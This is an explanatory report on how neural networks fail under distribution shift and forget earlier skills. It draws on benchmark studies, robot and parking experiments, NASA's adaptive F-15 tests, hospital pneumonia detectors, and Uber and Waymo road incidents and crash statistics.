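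The researchers also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts, but these mostly failed to beat standard training. The main exception was on toxic comments, where giving more weight to the worst-performing group raised its accuracy from 56 to 70 percent, still far below the average accuracy of 92 percent.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached a similar conclusion. On seven image datasets, carefully implemented standard training did at least as well as the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) explains that many of the earlier gains had come from inconsistent testing. It makes the same kind of controlled comparison for models that combine several types of input, and also tests them with corrupted or missing inputs.

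### New test sets and the linear relation

Even a careful attempt to recreate a test set can lower scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images from the same website as the originals, from a similar period and with the same labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The new score was close to a linear function of the old one:

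new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scores 75 percent on the original images would therefore score about 63 percent on the new ones, and one that scores 80 percent would score about 69 percent.

Researchers had used the original test set for nearly a decade, but tuning their models to it does not seem to explain the drop. Such tuning would have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones, and they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the difference to a bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones for quality. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. A lower score on new data can therefore partly reflect how researchers selected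 that data.

The linear pattern also holds for many larger shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They rescaled accuracy to stretch the range near 0 and 100 percent, and fitted a line relating models' accuracy on data like their training data to their accuracy on data from elsewhere. For satellite images, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation between models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. The relationship is far more regular than the theoretical bound on transfer requires.

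A developer could use such a line to predict how a higher score on familiar data would affect performance elsewhere. But a predictable loss can still be large, and the pattern has exceptions. In the tumour dataset, models with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50 percent (no better than guessing) and 95 percent at a new one. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced this spread but didn't eliminate it.

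Models that score better on data from the same source as their training data sometimes do worse on data from elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this in real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, choosing a model by its score on the familiar data rules out the models that do best elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

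A model with a better average score elsewhere can also be worse on some of the images. Suppose that model A scores 80 percent at home and model B scores 90. In another city, A gets 70 percent of daytime images and 60 percent of night images right, while B gets 90 and 50 percent. If there are equal numbers of day and night images, B has the better average, 70 percent compared with 65, but is worse at night. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of images on which models with higher home scores tended to score lower. Some of these groups contained more than half of a benchmark's shifted test images.

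Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks don't change the misleading cues enough to penalise models that use them. If the other city in the mailbox example also had pedestrians on crosswalks and mailboxes beside walls, the background rule would appear to transfer well. By their analysis, a benchmark that properly tests for shortcuts shouldn't show a strong positive relation between the two scores, so the linear relation is weaker evidence that shortcuts are rare.

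### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Broad pretraining can greatly improve performance on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues found that BiT, which was pretrained on more data than ResNet-50, scored twice as high on ObjectNet and nearly three times as high on pixelated images. BiT is also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data. The benefit also varies between tasks. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the relation between home and shifted scores for wildlife photographs, but not for satellite images.

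Fine-tuning can undo part of this benefit. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning all weights with training only a new last layer, across ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning all weights gave higher accuracy on familiar data (85 percent versus 83) but lower on shifted data (59 percent versus 66).

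A small example shows how this happens. Suppose pretraining has produced a feature that adds a daylight signal and a night signal, each with a weight of 1. A new last layer multiplies the feature by one more weight, which starts at 0. The output should be 1 for a pedestrian by day or by night, but the developers have only daylight images. With very small training steps, the results are:

| Method | Daylight weight | Night weight | Last-layer weight | Output by day | Output by night |
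|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the last layer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train all weights at once | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Train the last layer, then all weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all the weights train at once, the daylight weight and the last-layer weight rise together until the daylight output is correct. The night weight stays at 1 because the night signal is 0 in every training image, so its gradient is zero. The last-layer weight is then right for the changed daylight feature but too small for the unchanged night feature. If the last layer trains first, the daylight error is already zero when the other weights start training, so they don't change.

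Kumar and colleagues tested this two-step method on the same ten shifts. It beat full fine-tuning by an average of 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data. The harm from full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. When the features were weaker or the new data was very similar to the old, full fine-tuning could do better than training only the last layer. The harm is closely related to forgetting, since further training makes useful pretrained features less usable. Tests on the fine-tuning data can't detect it.

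### Whether scale solves the problem

All the accuracy figures above come from tests run in 2022 or earlier. Current vision-language models, which process images and text together, train on much larger and more varied collections from the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks from the ImageNet era tested image styles that were absent from the training data, whereas web-scale datasets may already contain those styles. If a model has trained on many sketches, a high score on sketches no longer shows that it can cope with an unfamiliar style.

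*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, explains that older tests often treated data as unfamiliar if it belonged to categories missing from the training set, a definition that doesn't work for models without a fixed list of categories. Collecting pictures of rare objects doesn't solve this, because those objects may already be familiar to the model and may have little practical relevance.

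Some researchers hope that scale and varied data will largely solve poor transfer. The linear relation supports this view, since better models usually do better on data from elsewhere too. BiT's results and the failure of most specialised methods to beat standard training also support it. Including a difficult condition in the training data is also a practical remedy. If the pedestrian detector trains on enough images from Los Angeles, ordinary streets there will resemble its training data.

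The opposing view is that scale makes more conditions familiar to a model, but not all of them. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, warns that strong models may still perform much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots or photographs with unusual lighting. Benchmarks also rarely vary the wording of prompts, so a good score may not hold when a user rewords a question. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) extends robustness tests of these models to naturally occurring difficult cases in classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and answering questions about images.

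Recent driving results also fit this second view. The 2026 model trained only in Boston had about twice as large a planning error in Singapore, though its training data was far narrower than a web-scale model's. On present evidence, scale makes failures rarer across the conditions that training data covers, which is a large practical gain. Scale provides much less assurance about rare conditions, and averages on broad benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in them.

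### Shifts that nobody has tested

A benchmark can contain only shifts that someone has thought of and collected data for, and robustness to one shift often doesn't carry over to another. *WILDS* cites models that are robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but reduced it on satellite images. Passing a fog test therefore doesn't show that a detector can handle snow or a person in a costume.

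Testing a model in more places gives better evidence of how it will perform, but only in places like those tested. Suppose a detector passes in all 20 cities that its developers picked at random from a list. They can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail in fewer than 14 percent of the cities on that list. The calculation doesn't apply to cities outside the list, or to the same cities after a new type of vehicle or road marking appears.

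## Experiments with control agents, robots and aircraft

Unlike a pedestrian detector's mistakes, a controller's mistakes change its next input, because each action moves the car or robot. If a steering network turns slightly too far, the next image shows the road from an angle that may be rare in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. The network can therefore cause a distribution shift even on the road where it trained.

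Suppose a steering network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong while the car is in a familiar position. Over 100 seconds, it makes one wrong decision on average if it always recovers at once, but about 368 if every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that, for networks that imitate an expert, the total penalty for such errors can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

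Feedback can also help a controller correct its errors. For example, a car that drifts left can steer back, and a controller that has practised such recoveries can tolerate many small errors. Reinforcement learning provides this practice because the agent trains on situations that its own mistakes create.

### Four kinds of parking space

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular spaces, then in diagonal spaces at 25 and 50 degrees, and finally in parallel spaces. Only the angle of the spaces changed. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on each task, using one of three algorithms:

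- PPO, the on-policy method from the walking "ant" experiment, discards its data after each round of updates.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy, which means that it also trains on experience from earlier versions of the agent. It keeps the last million steps in a replay buffer.
- Drama learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, and trains a PPO agent inside that model.

PPO and Drama lost most of their ability to park in perpendicular spaces as soon as training moved on to 25-degree spaces. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer was full after 1 million steps, and half of it was perpendicular parking. Each new step then replaced the oldest one, so perpendicular parking fell to a quarter of the buffer at step 1.25 million and none of it at step 1.5 million. Replay therefore only delayed forgetting. Drama's model of the car's motion could apply at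 any angle, but the agent trained inside it was as specific to the current task as ordinary PPO.

In another experiment, the training program picked one of the four tasks at random after each parking attempt. All three algorithms then did about as well on each task as agents trained only on that task, with the same average amount of training per task. The networks had enough capacity for all four tasks, so the order of training caused the forgetting.

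PPO's backward transfer was −0.904, meaning its success rate on the first three tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, improved this to −0.764 at best. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.5 to 10 hardly changed backward transfer but cut forward transfer from 0.067 to 0.031. A setting outside this narrow range might work better, since the method needed far stronger penalties on split MNIST.

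Parallel parking was difficult even for agents trained only on that task. With twice the training, PPO still succeeded only about 60 percent of the time. The researchers had designed the reward for perpendicular parking, and it compared the car's heading with a target heading. A car parallel to the kerb but facing the other way therefore got a low reward, although it was just as well parked. When the researchers rewarded both directions equally, the agent learned to stop next to the space, but it parked successfully only after they also changed the training settings. Preventing forgetting wouldn't have solved this problem, because the reward transferred poorly to parallel parking.

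The order of tasks also affected how well agents learned new tasks. Agents that started with parallel parking did worse on the other three tasks than agents that started with perpendicular parking. These results come from one simulated car park, with five runs each for PPO and SAC and three for Drama, so they are weak evidence about on-policy and off-policy methods in general.

### Pretraining, replay and on-policy learning

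The parking study and the finding that on-policy training causes less forgetting in language models can both be correct despite their apparent conflict, because the two studies compared different methods. Shenfeld and colleagues started from pretrained models and compared on-policy training with training on fixed examples. They didn't study off-policy methods that keep collecting new experience, as SAC does. Nolle and colleagues compared kinds of reinforcement learning without pretraining, and only SAC replayed data from old tasks. On-policy training may disturb a pretrained model less than fixed examples do, while replay protects old skills better than on-policy training alone.

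Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested this with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A pretrained model learned simulated tasks one after another by on-policy reinforcement learning, with low-rank updates (LoRA) and no replay. The researchers then changed one part of this recipe at a time. The table gives the average success rate after the last task, in percent, and forgetting in percentage points:

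| Training | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The small network's forgetting figure looks low only because the network learned so little. On-policy training was therefore not enough without a large pretrained model and LoRA.

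The rank of the updates doesn't fully explain LoRA's benefit. Even when a much higher rank made LoRA's changes about as complex on average as those of full fine-tuning, forgetting was only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning causes forgetting by drastically changing a few layers.

Pretrained robot models forget heavily when they learn from fixed demonstrations without replay. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* fine-tuned Pi0.5 on real robot arms. Backward transfer was −81.0 points over five one-arm tasks and −68.6 over five two-arm tasks. With well-tuned replay, it was +1.5 and +1.9. A buffer with 2 percent of the demonstrations prevented forgetting on average. In simulation, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that forgetting in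 two pretrained models on one set of tasks was 70 and 75 points without replay, 61 and 77 with elastic weight consolidation, and almost zero with replay.

Replay can still fail when a robot model learns by off-policy reinforcement learning. In *ACCRUE* (2026), plain replay left 34 points of forgetting in one sequence of tasks, while the paper's own method left 3. Developers therefore can't predict forgetting from the type of algorithm alone.

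### Unseen game levels and real hardware

Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on their training levels, which can't reveal poor transfer. To measure transfer, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun (2019), a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did better on those levels than on new ones. In Procgen (2020), a set of 16 such games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. These agents started from random weights, so the results don't show how well a large pretrained model would transfer.

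Moving a controller from a simulator to a real machine is a harder test of transfer. Developers often train in simulation because a simulated robot can fall millions of times without breaking. But real friction, motor delays and camera images differ from simulated ones, and a controller can learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulator.

Domain randomization varies details of the simulation, such as friction, during training. A controller trained with friction fixed at 0.7 may work only at that value. Varying friction between 0.5 and 0.9 forces the controller to handle the whole range, which may include the real value. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. On the real hand, the controller trained with randomization reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for the one trained without it. The controller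 trained with randomization still did much better in simulation than on the real hand. The method depends on engineers varying the right properties, since varying friction doesn't prepare a controller for a loose cable.

### Robot models under changed conditions

Many papers on vision-language-action models report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score above 90 percent by repeating memorised movements.

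Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on altered versions of these tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for two well-known models, and for a version of the first without a camera on the robot's wrist:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera | Pi0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
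| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Position of the outside camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |

The fairly good results with reworded instructions are misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, and made similar changes to other tasks, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task.

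Zhou and colleagues found that a model still reached for a bottle of salad dressing after they had removed it from the scene. This is an example of shortcut learning, since the usual position of an object was enough to succeed in training. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping two objects reduced success to 0 percent on all five tasks tested, with or without additional reinforcement learning beforehand.

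Newer models score higher on average but still have severe weaknesses. Pi0.5 scored 84.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus in a comparison by *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That paper's own model scored 88.1 percent with image noise but 9.8 percent when the camera moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent overall for its model, but 60.9 percent with camera changes and 58.4 percent with new object layouts. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,599 of the benchmark's 10,030 test variants change the camera, so a model could fail all of those and still score 84 percent.

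Changes in shadows, colour temperature or brightness caused little trouble in *RoboLab* (2026), a more realistic simulator, where models succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time. The models also tolerated changes to the outside camera fairly well, but usually succeeded only if the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position. A wrist camera can thus make a robot less sensitive to its surroundings, but the robot then depends on how precisely the camera is mounted.

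Faults can also occur between the model and the motors. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, including sensor errors and delayed or missing commands. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent. Delayed commands reduced success more than missing ones for every model. On average, the models kept 48 percent of their normal success rate with delays and 70 percent with missing commands. A delayed command can be wrong because the arm has moved before the command arrives.

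Their results also complicate the claim that models ignore language. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its normal success rate with most altered instructions, but almost none when the instruction included distracting text. Most of the other models did much better with the same distraction. Scores without disturbances didn't predict such differences. Two models that both scored 95 percent without disturbances scored 57 and 50 percent with them.

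Tests on real robots are much smaller. In *Juno* (2026), a frozen model succeeded in 20 of 20 trials under familiar conditions, 15 of 20 with a new background, and 14 of 20 when the working height changed as well. Adding new objects didn't lower the score further. The comparison model succeeded 8 times under familiar conditions and never in the three changed settings.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

In the 2000s, NASA used a modified F-15 fighter to test neural networks that kept learning in flight. They were meant to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a system failure. In the first design, a network trained on the ground stored how the aircraft responded to its controls. According to SpaceNews, one algorithm estimated the actual response in flight, and a second learned how it differed from the stored values. The second algorithm organised these corrections by flight condition, which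 should limit interference between what it learned in different conditions.

The second design didn't need to identify what had failed. As NASA describes it, the networks worked alongside a control law called dynamic inversion, which uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed for a desired motion. The networks learned corrections that reduced the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model.

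For example, suppose the control law is designed so that a certain command raises the nose at 10 degrees per second. One of the two movable tail surfaces is stuck, so the nose rises at only 5. The networks strengthen the command until the nose rises at 10 again. But moving only one tail surface also rolls the aircraft, so the networks have to correct that too.

The project limited the risk in several ways. A NASA fact sheet describes ground tests followed by flights within a restricted range of conditions, with simulated failures instead of real damage. *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, lists a conventional mode alongside the research mode. The engineers also built limiters to reduce the effect of wrong commands from the networks.

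Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe formation flights with one tail surface held still to simulate a failure. Adaptation by the neural networks generally improved pitch control, but it also introduced a tendency towards rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections made worse. In another test, which simulated a failure that made the aircraft less stable, adaptation improved stability, but the networks kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred. Because the networks only corrected a conventional control law, these flights provide little evidence about a deep network that flies an aircraft by itself.

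### What simulators and short trials leave untested

A simulator can reveal failures cheaply, but it includes only the physics and events its developers programmed. The real-robot study of Pi0.5 gives three further reasons why simulated tests can underestimate forgetting. The tasks often share the same robot and similar scenes. Models may also have seen the benchmark tasks during pretraining. Some experiments use data from all the tasks to set the scale of the robot's movements before training starts, which gives the model information about later tasks.

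Success rates also don't measure how dangerous a failure is. A robot arm that stops short of a cup and one that hits a person's hand both score 0. The disturbances in LIBERO-MOR occur one at a time, whereas a real robot could face a delayed command and a blocked camera together.

Short trials on real machines include real physics but few rare events. Twenty successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate of almost 14 percent, as with the detector that passed in 20 cities. They also provide no direct evidence about the effects of a worn motor, a slowly drifting sensor or a software update months later.

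## Evidence from hospitals and roads

Hospitals and robotaxi companies use neural networks on far more people than any trial includes, so their records contain rarer events than laboratory tests do. But these records seldom show what went wrong inside a network. Researchers get clearer evidence about a hospital model by running the finished model on another hospital's data.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

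In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. No hospital used these networks on patients, but the study shows what could happen if a hospital bought a detector trained elsewhere.

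The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The table gives the AUC on new patients, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Trained on images from | Same source | Other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
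| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | not applicable | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

Both networks trained on a single source did clearly worse on the other large source. The drop on the Indiana images was too small to distinguish from chance, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

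The network trained on both sources had the highest score on familiar data, but much of that score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. About nine in ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without looking at the lungs. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

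A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the X-ray for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Its clues included the markers that show which side of the body is which.

The researchers tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on familiar data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on familiar data but no better in Indiana. The experiment therefore showed that the difference in rates caused the shortcut learning.

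The combined network had the best score of the three in Indiana, although the intervals overlap. Training on two hospitals may have helped, even though the network did much worse elsewhere than its score on familiar data suggested. Differences in labelling, and not only in the images, may also account for some of the losses. People labelled the Indiana images, while software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports.

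A detector can also get worse without its AUC falling, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for scores above 0.5, and at a new hospital every score is half as high. The AUC stays the same, but the detector misses most of the cases it would have caught before. Zech and colleagues chose a new alarm threshold for each test set, which a hospital could do only after collecting its own labelled images.

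### Results from other hospitals and clinics

Performance losses between hospitals vary widely. Zech and colleagues cite a large study by Ting and colleagues in which the AUC of eye-disease detectors ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. In *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images*, a pneumonia detector had an AUC of 0.9949 in the main group of patients and 0.9835 in a second group.

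*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports a larger difference. Four standard networks classified children's X-rays from a public collection in Guangzhou as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. In the same experiments on images from a hospital in Hainan, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.19 lower. For viral pneumonia, one network's score was 0.32 lower. The Hainan diagnoses also drew on laboratory tests for the pathogen, so stricter labels may explain part of the gap.

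Using a model in clinics can reveal problems that don't appear in tests on stored images. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a field study of the company's screening system for diabetic eye disease, which nurses used in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system refused to grade photographs below a set quality. In the first six months it rejected 21 percent of about 1,800 images, partly because some clinics had no darkened room for taking them. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see that nothing was wrong.

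The lighting in these clinics caused a distribution shift, but the quality check made the system reject the affected images instead of misdiagnosing them. A rejection is safer for the patient than a wrong diagnosis if the specialist visit takes place. The study observed how clinics used the system and did not measure how accurately it diagnosed the images it accepted.

### The fatal Uber crash in Tempe

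One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. After each change it did not use her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

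A detector trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles at night might well change its classification like this, so poor transfer is a plausible part of the explanation. But the NTSB's findings concern the design of the system and its supervision. The software made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It also delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Better transfer, an attentive driver or a different braking rule might each have prevented the crash.

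Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also warn in *Rise of the machines* that crashes this severe may not represent how automated cars behave more broadly. They mention the Tempe crash and one in which a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each crash contributed to the end of the company's programme.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has documented an update that made its cars' behaviour worse. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing.

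Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software already had features that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Waymo states that the fault appeared only with this release.

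The first known case occurred on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that Waymo had received at least four more violations since the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these, from 12 January. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Unlike the error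 in the recall, the immediate error here was a person's, though the car's software also acted on the wrong answer.

NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. The regulator found that most of the incidents it knew of came after the correction, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 9 November 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The query is not a finding of fault. The NTSB's investigation also remains open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

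The cars didn't necessarily get worse after the correction, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, while almost a year passed between the correction and the query, so there could be more incidents after the correction even at a lower rate.

Calculating a rate requires the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, and the company has said only that this happens thousands of times a week. Its comparison with more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin doesn't account for the many more miles people drive there. The counts also depend on whether buses have cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, as the bus in the January incident did. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, but a district whose buses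 lack such cameras would miss many of them.

### Why the records don't identify forgetting

The August release caused what software engineers call a regression, the loss of behaviour that worked before an update. Catastrophic forgetting can cause regressions, but Waymo doesn't mention it in its report. The cars usually slowed or stopped before they moved off again, so they could still recognise a school bus. The network that predicts what other road users will do might have forgotten how buses behave, but a more accurate predictor could have caused the same fault.

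For example, suppose the old software predicted that a stopped bus would stay stopped, so the rule about blocking buses never applied. The new software might correctly predict that the driver wanted to leave soon, which would trigger the rule too early. The network would then have improved while the car's behaviour got worse. Waymo's remedy fits this explanation, since it stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but it would also have hidden the effects of forgetting in the predictor.

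None of the road or hospital cases above can be traced to catastrophic forgetting. One reason is that most networks are frozen in use, so they can forget only when developers retrain them for a new release. Developers then test the new version on situations the old one handled, and a large drop in performance would usually stop the release. They can also prevent most forgetting by training on old and new data together.

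Companies also rarely publish enough to identify the cause. An outside investigator would have to run the old and new networks on the same recordings and know what data each had trained on. Even a recall report needn't include this information. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, though it described the faulty behaviour elsewhere in the report. The lack of a confirmed case and regressions like this one are therefore both weak evidence of how common forgetting is in such products.

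### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual incidents show how a system can fail but not how often. For that, Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table gives crashes per million miles. The last column contains 95 percent confidence intervals that follow from Waymo's counts if the human rate is exact:

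| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row is based on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human crash rate, which requires several adjustments.

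Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent. The company also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common on dense streets.

Waymo's employees developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Waymo refocused the website on the most severe outcomes in June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The downloads still include minor crashes.

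Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. They read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have called the police about. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

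Despite the overall agreement, the human crash rates differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the figure in the IIHS study is 1.27. The study covers a wider urban area and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes or for the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's figures, and about 76 percent fewer on those in the IIHS study.

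The IIHS study still relies on Waymo for mileage data and crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) suggests that company descriptions can mislead readers. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 7 of those crashes.

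Jang also examined the effect of empty cars. Robotaxis often drive without passengers, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Among the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all companies, 28 percent caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with someone inside, the share rose to 44 percent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. That part of the reduction in injuries benefits the public but doesn't come from better driving.

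Newer cars have better safety equipment, which could also have favoured Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 percent fewer than the latest human-driven models. According to Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with the company.

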